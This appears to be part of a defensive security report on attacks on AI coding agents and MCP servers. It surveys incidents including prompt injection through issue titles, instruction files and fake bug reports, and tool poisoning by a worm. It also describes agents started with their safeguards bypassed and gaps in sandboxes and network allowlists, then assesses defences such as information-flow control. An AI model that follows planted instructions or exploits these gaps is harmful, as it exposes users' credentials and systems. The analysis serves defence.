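On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a program that JavaScript developers use to build software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week. The attack, known as s1ngularity, used a script that ran as soon as someone installed the package and told coding agents to search for secrets. According to the security company Snyk, the script tried Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, and started them with settings that bypass their safeguards. The user therefore saw an ordinary installation and had no agent action to approve. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) describes the same method.

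The attackers posted the stolen credentials on public GitHub pages, which makes the theft unusually well documented. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets in 1,346 repositories, most of them credentials for GitHub. This count covers the whole attack and does not show how much the agents contributed. Okta cites a researcher who compared the attack to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a computer with trusted programs already on it.

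In September 2025 Koi Security found a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer had copied the code of Postmark's own server and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but the next added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

The agent called the email tool with the right recipient and text, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. An approval dialog that displayed every argument in full would have been accurate but would not have shown the hidden recipient. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the extra line told agents to make the copies, but Koi Security's account places it in the server's code, where no model would read it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record based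 on a report from Google's open-source security team, also classifies the package as malicious code.

The number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads, but some were probably repeat installations or earlier versions without the malicious code. Koi Security's figure of thousands of stolen emails must be an estimate, since the real number could only be found in the developer's inbox. The company also says developers had come to trust the tool in their daily work, which is hard to reconcile with the reported dates. The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September and The Stack dates the malicious update to 17 September, which would have left two days for that trust to develop.

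The latest case, from December 2026, also involves malicious servers. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The security company Apiiro ran one on an isolated Windows machine. The malware started when the agent launched the server, before any tool call, so refusing a later call would have made no difference. The malware stole data and replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own, so that the user's next payment would go to them.

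The attackers' 23 addresses have received about $49,900 since February, valued at mid-November prices. These receipts are not proven losses, and Apiiro did not publish a number of victims. An earlier campaign used the same data-stealing program, so some of the payments may have come from people who never installed an MCP server.

The fake servers were easy to find and looked popular. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made almost all of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, which made the projects look actively maintained.

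### Thefts from the systems around agents

A legitimate MCP server can expose its users through an ordinary security flaw. In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the security engineer David (2026) summarises a case that the German web host Mittwald has confirmed. Mittwald offers an MCP server that lets AI assistants manage customers' hosting accounts. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which prove to a website that someone has already logged in, and then compromised 56 customer projects. The attacker did not have to mislead any assistant. Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of log entries.

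Attackers have also exploited records of agents' work. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) describes a breach at Cursor that began with an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. The key gave access to stored traces, which record what coding agents did in past sessions. Some traces contained working credentials, which the attackers used to enter more of Cursor's systems and steal information from several software services. Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of its users had traces exposed.

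Those credentials had entered the record during ordinary sessions. An agent that reads a password may therefore expose it a year later, even if it never sends the password to a malicious tool.

On 29 October 2026 the attackers also used a stolen credential for Cursor's extension marketplace to publish altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) reports that the altered versions were available for about 11 hours. These versions collected details of the user's machine, including the names of environment variables, and tried to add the attackers' SSH key to the list of keys that may log in. Wiz's researchers had changed the same list in their GhostApproval demonstration by misleading an agent with a link, whereas the altered extension used ordinary code.

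### Thefts that began with a misled agent

In two cases, an agent reportedly followed instructions that an attacker had planted. The first involved Cline, a coding agent with a command-line version that developers install from npm. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an account from the blog grith.ai. An attacker wrote instructions into the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI bot that sorted incoming issues carried them out. This gave the attacker the token for publishing Cline's package.

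On 17 February 2026 the attacker published a new version of Cline. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory on the release, the only change was an extra installation step that added OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The new version was downloaded about 4,000 times in those eight hours. Developers who installed it also got a second agent with wide access to their machines.

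The attacker must have had the token, because the release required it. The evidence for the bot's role is the blog's account, which is plausible because Aikido had shown that agents running automatically on GitHub issues can leak secrets in this way. Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, a summary of Cline's own explanation, confirms that the token was compromised and states that the release delivered no malicious code. The only known loss is therefore the token, which belonged to Cline rather than its users.

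The evidence for the second case is weaker. FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It*, a blog post, retells an incident that the security company Field Effect detected in April 2026. A developer had copied a project that looked legitimate. Its configuration led the agent, Claude Code running inside Cursor, to download and start a program that steals credentials. The credentials left the machine less than two minutes after the attack began. If the account is accurate, planted text led to a theft from an individual developer, although the malware needed no further help from a model once the agent had started it.

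### Malicious instructions with no known loss

The closest incident to Invariant Labs' addition experiment is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which the security company Socket described in February 2026. It arrived in at least 19 npm packages, according to the security company Field Effect. *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs (Raj, 2026), explains that the packages had names similar to those of popular ones, including Claude Code's. Much of the worm was conventional malware that stole credentials and copied itself into other projects.

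One part of the worm also installed a rogue MCP server and added it to the configuration of Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf, so the user did not choose the server. Its tools had names that suggested harmless tasks, such as indexing a project or checking its packages. CyberInsider reports that they contained hidden instructions to collect SSH keys, AWS credentials, npm tokens and environment variables without informing the user, which is a form of tool poisoning. A user who checked the list of connected tools might have noticed an unfamiliar one, but its name would not have looked suspicious.

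None of these accounts includes a specific case of an agent handing over a secret because of the rogue server. npm and GitHub removed the packages after the researchers reported them. According to SC Media, Socket could not determine whether the packages' makers were also responsible for Shai-Hulud, an earlier npm worm, or had imitated it.

The worm's own code could already open the same files, so it is unclear why the attackers added the server. They may have wanted longer access, since the server stays in the configuration after the user deletes the package and can reach secrets the user adds later. Whatever the reason, the rogue server shows that at least one group thought tool poisoning was worth adding to malware that already worked.

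In October 2026, Forever Security's monitoring software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempt to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Agents such as Codex read files with this name for instructions when they start in a folder. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it directed the agent to change its own configuration, after which the agent could install malware or give away its login token. The company reports that it intervened before any malicious code ran, so nothing left the machine.

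Forever Security argues that a website put the file in the Downloads folder, because a web page can save a file there without a click. To test this, its researchers built a page that did so and had Codex open the folder on an isolated machine. Codex followed the instructions in the attacker's original file and ran the malicious package. A similar attack worked on Claude Code. The tests show that the route works, but not that anyone used it against this customer. David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company could not determine how the file had arrived. The user might have downloaded it with something else.

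The company also claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, since an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. That goes too far, because a client could ask the user before following a file in a folder that websites can write to. Running a coding agent in Downloads is apparently common. About half of Forever Security's customers do it, though one security company's customers may not be typical. Google Cloud warns more generally that instruction files can change which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts without containing any exploit code.

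### A demonstration on other companies' machines

Researchers usually test attacks on their own machines. In June 2026 Tenet Security went further with what it calls "agentjacking", an attack through the error-tracking service Sentry. Websites that use Sentry publish an identifier that lets anyone submit an error report but not read existing ones. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an attacker can use this identifier to file a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a fault. When a developer asks an agent to fix open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command it recommends.

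Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations that were open to an attack that uses false bug reports to hijack AI coding agents, and more than 100 agents that acted on the reports. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, the agents belonged to more than 100 companies, one of them among the 100 largest in the United States. Tenet stole nothing, and its command downloaded only Tenet's own harmless package, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A malicious package would have run with the developers' full permissions. Sentry responded with a content filter, which does not stop agents from treating other tools' results as instructions.

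Tenet reports a success rate of 85% with popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. This rate can't be a share of all the exposed organisations, since 100 of 2,388 is about 4%. It is much higher than the 6.7% that Syed and Yasaei measured for instructions in a tool's output. One likely reason is that the user had asked the agent to repair errors, so following repair advice looked like part of the task. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack.

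### How much of the harm fits a poisoned tool description

The cases differ in what carried out the attack and in whether an agent first had to follow planted text:

| Case | What carried out the attack | Text that misled an agent | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Install script, with agents as search tools | None, since the script started the agents itself | 2,349 secrets |
| postmark-mcp | Server's code | None | Copies of emails, number unknown |
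| Fake cryptocurrency servers | Server's code | None | About $49,900 received by the attackers |
| Mittwald | Flaw in an honest server | None | Session tokens and 56 compromised projects |
| Cursor | Stolen access key, then a malicious extension | None | Traces, credentials and other company data |
| Cline | Bot that sorted issues | Title of an issue | One publishing token |
| Field Effect's April case | Agent, then ordinary malware | Project configuration | Credentials from one machine |
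| Socket's npm worm | Ordinary malware and a rogue server | Tool descriptions | None known through the rogue server |
| Planted file in Downloads | Agent, until monitoring software stopped it | Instruction file | None |
| Agentjacking | Agent | Error report | None, as it was a demonstration |

None of the seven cases with a known loss involved a poisoned tool description. In five, the attackers did not have to trick a model. The Nx attack did use agents for hidden work, but its script had switched off their safeguards and instructed them directly. The other two losses began with text planted in an issue and in a project's files. On this evidence, the main danger of an unfamiliar MCP server so far has been its code.

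That fits the attackers' incentives, because a server that runs under the developer's account can take files without the agent's help. Attackers would have more reason to poison tool descriptions if more developers used sandboxed or remote servers.

The public record probably also understates tool poisoning, because malicious code is easier to find than a malicious tool description. Koi Security's software flagged postmark-mcp because of the extra line, which anyone can still examine in a saved copy of the package. A remote server's tool description may exist only on the attacker's computer, and the attacker can change it back after the theft. The victim's log would show a permitted file read and an ordinary tool call. Someone who later discovers that an SSH key was stolen might never connect the theft with a tool that added two numbers. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence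 that large thefts by this method are not yet routine, but it does little to rule out small ones.

### How common malicious tools are in public registries

A survey of public servers could find poisoned descriptions that no victim has noticed. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026) presented a survey of 15,465 servers by the security company OX. OX found no vetting by the marketplaces that listed them. Some servers were at expired web addresses, and others ran on machines connected through consumer tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet.

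These findings measure how exposed users are, not how many servers are malicious. An expired address is dangerous because a stranger can register it and answer calls from everyone still connected to it, but in most cases the owner has probably just abandoned the project. Developers also use tunnels for innocent reasons, such as testing a server before paying for hosting. Counting all such servers as malicious would produce many false positives.

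A scanner that reads tool descriptions would have the same difficulty, since legitimate descriptions also contain conditions and instructions for the model. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 15,465 servers is malicious, or about 15, and that a scanner flags all of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 324 servers, 309 of them harmless. If nobody checked the flagged servers by hand, the published rate of malicious servers would be about 2%, some twenty times the true rate.

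A count of malicious servers can also be too low because scanners miss malicious tools. Four real scanners missed at least 97% of the ContextLeak descriptions. The count would also leave out servers that developers copy straight from GitHub, like the fake cryptocurrency tools. The share of servers that are malicious does not show what share of users is at risk. The Stack reports that postmark-mcp had about 1,500 downloads a week, while a registry may list thousands of servers that hardly anyone has installed.

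## Limits that hold even if the model and the user are fooled

If the operating system refuses to open a private key, the agent cannot leak it, whatever an attacker told the model and whatever the user approved. Limits of this kind work outside the model and do not rely on anyone noticing an attack. To compare them, suppose that the model follows the addition tool's malicious description exactly and the user allows every call. The theft then takes up to five steps:

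1. The client puts the description into the model's context.
2. The agent opens the user's private SSH key.
3. The client sends the key to the MCP server as an argument.
4. A server on the user's machine forwards the key to the attacker. A remote server skips this step because it already belongs to the attacker.
5. The attacker logs in with the key.

| Limit | Where it can stop the theft | When it fails |
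|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Step 2 | The sandbox does not cover the tool that opens the file |
| Network allowlist | Step 4 | The server is remote, or an allowed site can carry the key |
| Hardware-held key | Step 5 | The attacker uses the key through the agent |
| Short-lived credential | Step 5, after it expires | The attacker acts before then |
| Narrow database role | Step 2, if the target is a table | The role can read the table |
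| Pinned tool definition | Step 1, if the description changed after approval | The description was malicious from the start, or a reviewer accepts the change |
| Information-flow control | Step 3 | No rule covers the key |

### File sandboxes

With a file sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file against a list of permitted paths. The same list applies to any program that a sandboxed command starts, so a command that does more than its name suggests still can't open files outside those paths.

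The default sandboxes of current coding agents restrict writing much more than reading, which protects files from damage but not from theft. The settings below come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in the default settings | Off | On | On |
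| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Whether they can read SSH keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | New sites need approval | Off | Off |

The addition tool's theft therefore gets past step 2 in all three. Developers can choose stricter settings. In Codex, they can forbid reading the SSH folder, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains, though the feature is still in beta. Cursor has an option that lets sandboxed commands access only one file in that folder, the list of servers the user has connected to before. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so developers have to turn on the sandbox and name the folder.

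Even then, the agent may have another way to read the key. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules, so blocking the SSH folder only in the sandbox settings does not block that tool. MCP servers also run outside Claude Code's sandbox, with the user's full access, and Codex's sandbox does not cover them either. The code editor Zed currently sandboxes only its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools.

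To close these gaps, a developer can run the whole agent in a container, an isolated environment that contains only the folders someone shares with it, or in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes both, along with a program that sandboxes the entire Claude Code process. If a container does not include the SSH folder, step 2 fails for the agent and for any server running in the same container. The conversation and the project's own files, including any live password in an .env file, remain accessible.

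A sandbox can also block edits made through links like those that misled users in the GhostApproval tests. Vaughan's *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* cites a test in Codex's public code in which an edit fails because it goes through a link to a file outside the project. However, a user can still approve a command that runs outside the sandbox, so Vaughan's broader claim that Codex stops what other agents cannot goes too far.

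The main drawback of a sandbox is that some software stops working. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker fails and most database programs cannot connect. Anthropic's usual remedy is to run such commands outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If one of these commands runs a script that the agent can edit, the agent can use the script to run any code with that access. Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. A saved rule that allows the command also approves the retry, though developers can turn retries off. Cursor reports that its agents at first kept repeating blocked commands without asking for the permission they needed.

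### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the sites that a program may contact. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested site's name against the list. The list starts empty, and a new site needs approval unless the developer has chosen to block all unlisted sites. Codex blocks all network access until the user turns it on. If the user does so without adding rules for particular sites, commands can contact any address.

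These lists would not stop the addition tool, because the key leaves in a tool call that the client sends, not in a shell command. A firewall around the whole agent works better against a server on the user's machine, because the server receives the key in step 3 but cannot forward it in step 4. The firewall does not help against a remote server, since it has to allow the server's address for the tool to work. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, recommends allowlists on the grounds that they block the connection even when a poisoned tool tries to send data out. That is true if the data goes to a third address, but not if the attacker owns the tool's server.

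Data can also leave through an allowed site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com creates a path for exfiltration, because anyone can open an account there. The proxy receives the same site name whether the agent uploads code to the user's project or a private key to the attacker's. Researchers exploited this weakness in Claude Cowork by getting it to upload files to the researchers' own Anthropic account. Default lists of allowed sites can be long. The one in Docker's sandboxes covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, according to Docker's *Policies*.

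The name that the proxy checks may also be false. An encrypted web request typically contains the site's name twice, once where a proxy can read it and once inside the encryption. In domain fronting, a program puts an allowed name on the outside and a different one inside, and some shared hosting networks deliver the request to the site named inside. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it may miss the mismatch. A company can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but that proxy can read every password and document that passes through it.

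Allowlists also slow work down. Course slides from UT Austin warn students that agents cannot install software packages when Codex's network access is off. OpenAI accepts some of this delay in its own work. It describes running Codex under a company-wide policy that allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Credentials the agent never holds

A developer can keep an SSH key on a hardware device that never releases it. The key file on the computer then contains only a reference to the device. The agent can still open this file and send it to the attacker, but step 5 fails because the attacker does not have the device.

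While the device is plugged in, however, the agent can use it to log in. Many devices require a touch for each login, which proves that someone is present. Few can show which server the login is for, so a user who is expecting a login may approve the attacker's instead. Developers also cannot leave an agent to work unattended if every login needs a touch.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they steal. A company can set its servers to accept an SSH key only with a certificate that expires after, say, eight hours. If the agent leaks the key and certificate six hours after the certificate is issued, the attacker has two hours left to use them. That may be enough, since in Field Effect's April case the credentials left the machine within two minutes of the attack starting. An attacker who gets in can also add a permanent key. The company has to run a service that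 issues certificates, and its developers have to sign in every day.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex makes secrets available while it sets up a project and removes them before the agent starts. The agent therefore cannot leak them, but it also cannot run tests that need them.

A separate process can also sign in for the agent. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of an access token. When a command contacts an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. When Cursor runs in Docker's sandbox, Docker handles the sign-in on the host computer, so the credentials never enter the sandbox. If the attacker had used the addition tool's description to request a token protected in this way, they would have received a useless placeholder.

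This does not work for the SSH key. The proxy can insert a token into a web request, but SSH never transmits the private key. The developer therefore has to block the key file completely, which also prevents Git, the standard program for exchanging code, from using the key inside the sandbox. Git can use web requests with a placeholder token instead, but the proxy then has to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental feature. The protection also covers only sandboxed commands, so Claude Code's file-reading tool needs its own rule.

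An agent that never sees a token can still misuse the access the token gives, for instance by publishing private code. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter design called SUDP. A custodian program holds the credentials, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation and performs only that operation. This prevents the agent from reusing an approval for something else, but it depends on the user reading the description.

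### Narrow database roles

Suppose the addition tool's description contains an instruction to supply a table of integration tokens instead of an SSH key. The agent queries the database in step 2 and passes the rows to the server in step 3. As in the Supabase demonstration, a read-only role would not prevent this, because the agent could still read the table.

A narrow database role can stop the theft at step 2, though an attacker can still steal whatever the role can read. If the role can read only the orders and products tables, the database refuses the query for tokens and the agent has no tokens to send. An administrator can also create a view, a stored query that exposes selected columns, so that an agent analysing sales sees order totals without customers' names.

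The limits on a database role hold only if the agent cannot switch to another role. For example, an .env file in the project folder may contain an administrator's password, which the agent can read and use. A role without write permission is also safer than a read-only setting on the connection, because in PostgreSQL the agent can often turn that setting off from the same connection.

Someone has to decide in advance which database tables each task needs, and an agent investigating an unexpected fault may need a table nobody thought of. Users also have to choose to restrict their agents. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, only about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's tools. Many of the others may need their agents to write, since an agent in read-only mode cannot propose code changes.

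### Pinning tool definitions by hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. To pin a tool, the client records the fingerprint of the tool's definition when the user approves it. Each time the client fetches the definition again, it recomputes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint has changed, the client withholds the new definition from the model until someone approves it.

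The fingerprint has to cover everything the model reads, including the names, descriptions and default values of the inputs. The client also has to put the fields in a fixed order before computing the fingerprint, or a server that lists the same fields in a different order will trigger a false alarm.

Pinning does not stop the addition tool that Invariant Labs built, because its description was already malicious when the user approved it. In a rug pull, the user first approves a harmless version, and the client detects the later switch at step 1. But a user who allows everything will also allow the new description. For the limit to hold even when the user is careless, the client has to reject changed definitions or send them to another reviewer. Microsoft's guide recommends that companies keep a register of approved tools, lock their versions and review every change to a description.

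Pinning a tool's definition also doesn't detect changes to the server's code. A company can pin the program too if the server is local, but a remote server's owner can change the code at any time, and the client has no way to check it. Zhou and Zhang point out that if a tool starts forwarding data to another company, that is a new disclosure even if the tool's name and inputs stay the same.

Some systems have the publisher sign each version of a tool's definition. One of these, ETDI, also records the permissions the tool needs. A signature proves who published the definition, which helps against impostors, but a malicious publisher can still sign a malicious description.

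The check fits most naturally in the application that runs the agent, because that application receives every definition before the model does. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared existing MCP defences with the parts of the system that would have to enforce them, and found that most focus on individual tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain.

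The main burden is reviewing legitimate updates. A developer with ten servers that each change once a month will have about ten changes a month to review, and more if the servers add tools over time. Showing only the difference between the old and new text makes each review shorter.

### Information-flow control

A file sandbox has to treat the private key as either readable or not. Information-flow control lets the agent use the key but restricts where it can go. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. With two levels, public below private, the rule for a result made from *x* and *y* is

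label(result) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*)).

The system lets data go to a destination only if the data's label is no higher than the level the destination may receive. In the addition example, 17 and 25 are public and the server may receive only public data, so a call that sends just those numbers goes through. The key is private, so when the agent copies it into the spare argument, the argument becomes private and the system blocks the call at step 3. Encoding the key first makes no difference, because the label depends on where the data came from, not what it looks like.

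A second set of labels records whether data is trusted. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and a rule can prevent untrusted data from determining, for example, the recipient of a payment.

Once a language model has read a secret, the system has to treat all the model's later output as secret. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping some data out of the planning model.

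#### CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that calls the tools. A second model, which cannot call any tools, handles untrusted text, such as by summarising a web page. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in the web page can distort the summary but cannot add a step to the program.

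The addition tool attacks a different part of CaMeL. CaMeL trusts tool descriptions, so the planning model reads the malicious one and may write a program that opens the key and passes it to the addition tool. Separating the two models does not prevent this. The theft stops only at step 3, and only if the developer uses a policy that forbids sending the key to that server.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, one agent fetched job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. A second agent had the applications summarised and sent the summary to a third, asking it to forward the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the planted text came to be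 treated as trusted as it passed between them. The researchers then built an extension, multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. In tests without policies on where data could go, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL agents and 12.9% with no defence.

#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that FIDES labels the planning model's entire context by how private and trustworthy its contents are. FIDES checks each call against this label and the labels of the call's arguments. Once the agent has read the SSH key, the context is labeled private, so FIDES blocks the call to the addition server. To avoid blocking everything else, FIDES can hide selected data from the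 planning model.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES does not track secrets through choices that depend on data. This gap is deliberate, and it means an agent could reveal one bit of a key by calling one tool rather than another, without putting any of the key into an argument. FIDES also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, which was switched off in its own evaluation.

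#### Planning before reading the descriptions

A system called ACE stops the addition tool at step 1. It works out what kind of tool the task needs from the user's request alone, and makes its plan before any installed tool's description reaches the planning model. For "add 17 and 25", the plan calls for a tool that takes two numbers. The system then looks for an installed tool that fits, so the demand for a key never influences the plan. Girrens and Wang offer the same method as an option in their own system, SPA, where it often failed because the system could not match the planned tool to an installed one.

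### What the labels cost

FIDES's authors reported only a modest loss of usefulness, but tests in 2026 found larger costs. Most of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as booking travel or handling messages in Slack, in which an attacker has planted instructions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks each system completed with no attack under way:

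| System and test | Without flow rules | With flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks that span several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.8, Slack tasks | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| ELBA with Claude Opus 4.8, Slack tasks | 16 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

CaMeL's loss on the Slack tasks came mostly from its rules, not from dividing the work between two models. With the four models tested, it completed 13 to 17 tasks without the rules and only 4 to 6 with them. This helps explain a more hopeful result from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who found that multi-CaMeL's loss tended to shrink as models improved. Better models write better plans, but they cannot complete a task that a rule forbids. SPA's losses came mainly from rules against using untrusted data in important actions, and many legitimate tasks require that. To pay an invoice, for instance, an agent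 has to take the account number from a document that someone else wrote.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on a larger test set. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have lowered its score. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 tasks but let through a small number of attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's code for forbidden data flows before running it. This system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without a separate planning model.

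Writing a complete plan in advance is also harder for some kinds of work. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

Long tasks also suffer from label creep. Anything that private data touches is labelled private too, so the system blocks more and more actions as the task goes on. An agent that reads an SSH key to fix a login problem may then be unable to search the web for the error message. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents, without language models. Dividing a task among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no arrangement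 removed the problem. Adding agents also adds connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, there are 10 connections among 5 agents and 190 among 20.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to lower a label, known as declassification. For example, a user might approve sending a summary of a private file to a colleague. The labels can at least make the approval request precise, since the system has a record that the data is private and where it is going. But if the user approves without reading the request, the key can be sent out the same way.

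### Labels in real products

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), each piece of content is labelled as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels pass automatically through tool calls. The framework checks the rules before a sensitive tool runs. Developers using the framework can add flow control without building it themselves, but they still have to get the labels and rules right.

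An outside MCP server is a poor source for those labels. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a way for tools to label how sensitive or trustworthy their data is, but the protocol's maintainers point out that an untrusted server can supply false annotations. The addition server could be labeled by its own operator as fit to receive private data, so the company or the user has to set that label.

### Whether strict limits leave a useful agent

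People use agents that can read widely, install software and change their plans, and each of these limits restricts some of that. The task-completion figures support the objection that strict limits remove too much. A developer whose agent fails at most tasks will probably switch the protection off, and the exceptions people add to sandboxes show how this can happen gradually. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default.

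Limits can also give an agent more freedom. Anthropic says sandboxing drastically reduces permission prompts, because commands that cannot leave the sandbox do not need individual approval. The limits do not depend on how well a particular model resists attacks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) found that information-flow control worked about equally well with three different models, because the model did not decide when the rules applied.

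The worst figures also come from strict rules applied to office tasks, many of which consist of moving information from one person or service to another. Much of a coding agent's work, by contrast, stays inside one project. Forbidding access to the SSH folder barely hinders an agent that is fixing a function and running its tests, but it greatly hinders one that is repairing a server. None of these studies measured how much ordinary coding work each limit prevents.

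Some of the loss is avoidable, because an agent can often complete the same task with less access. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report that an agent could prepare either on the user's machine or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none. An agent working this way would not need an outside server to add two numbers.
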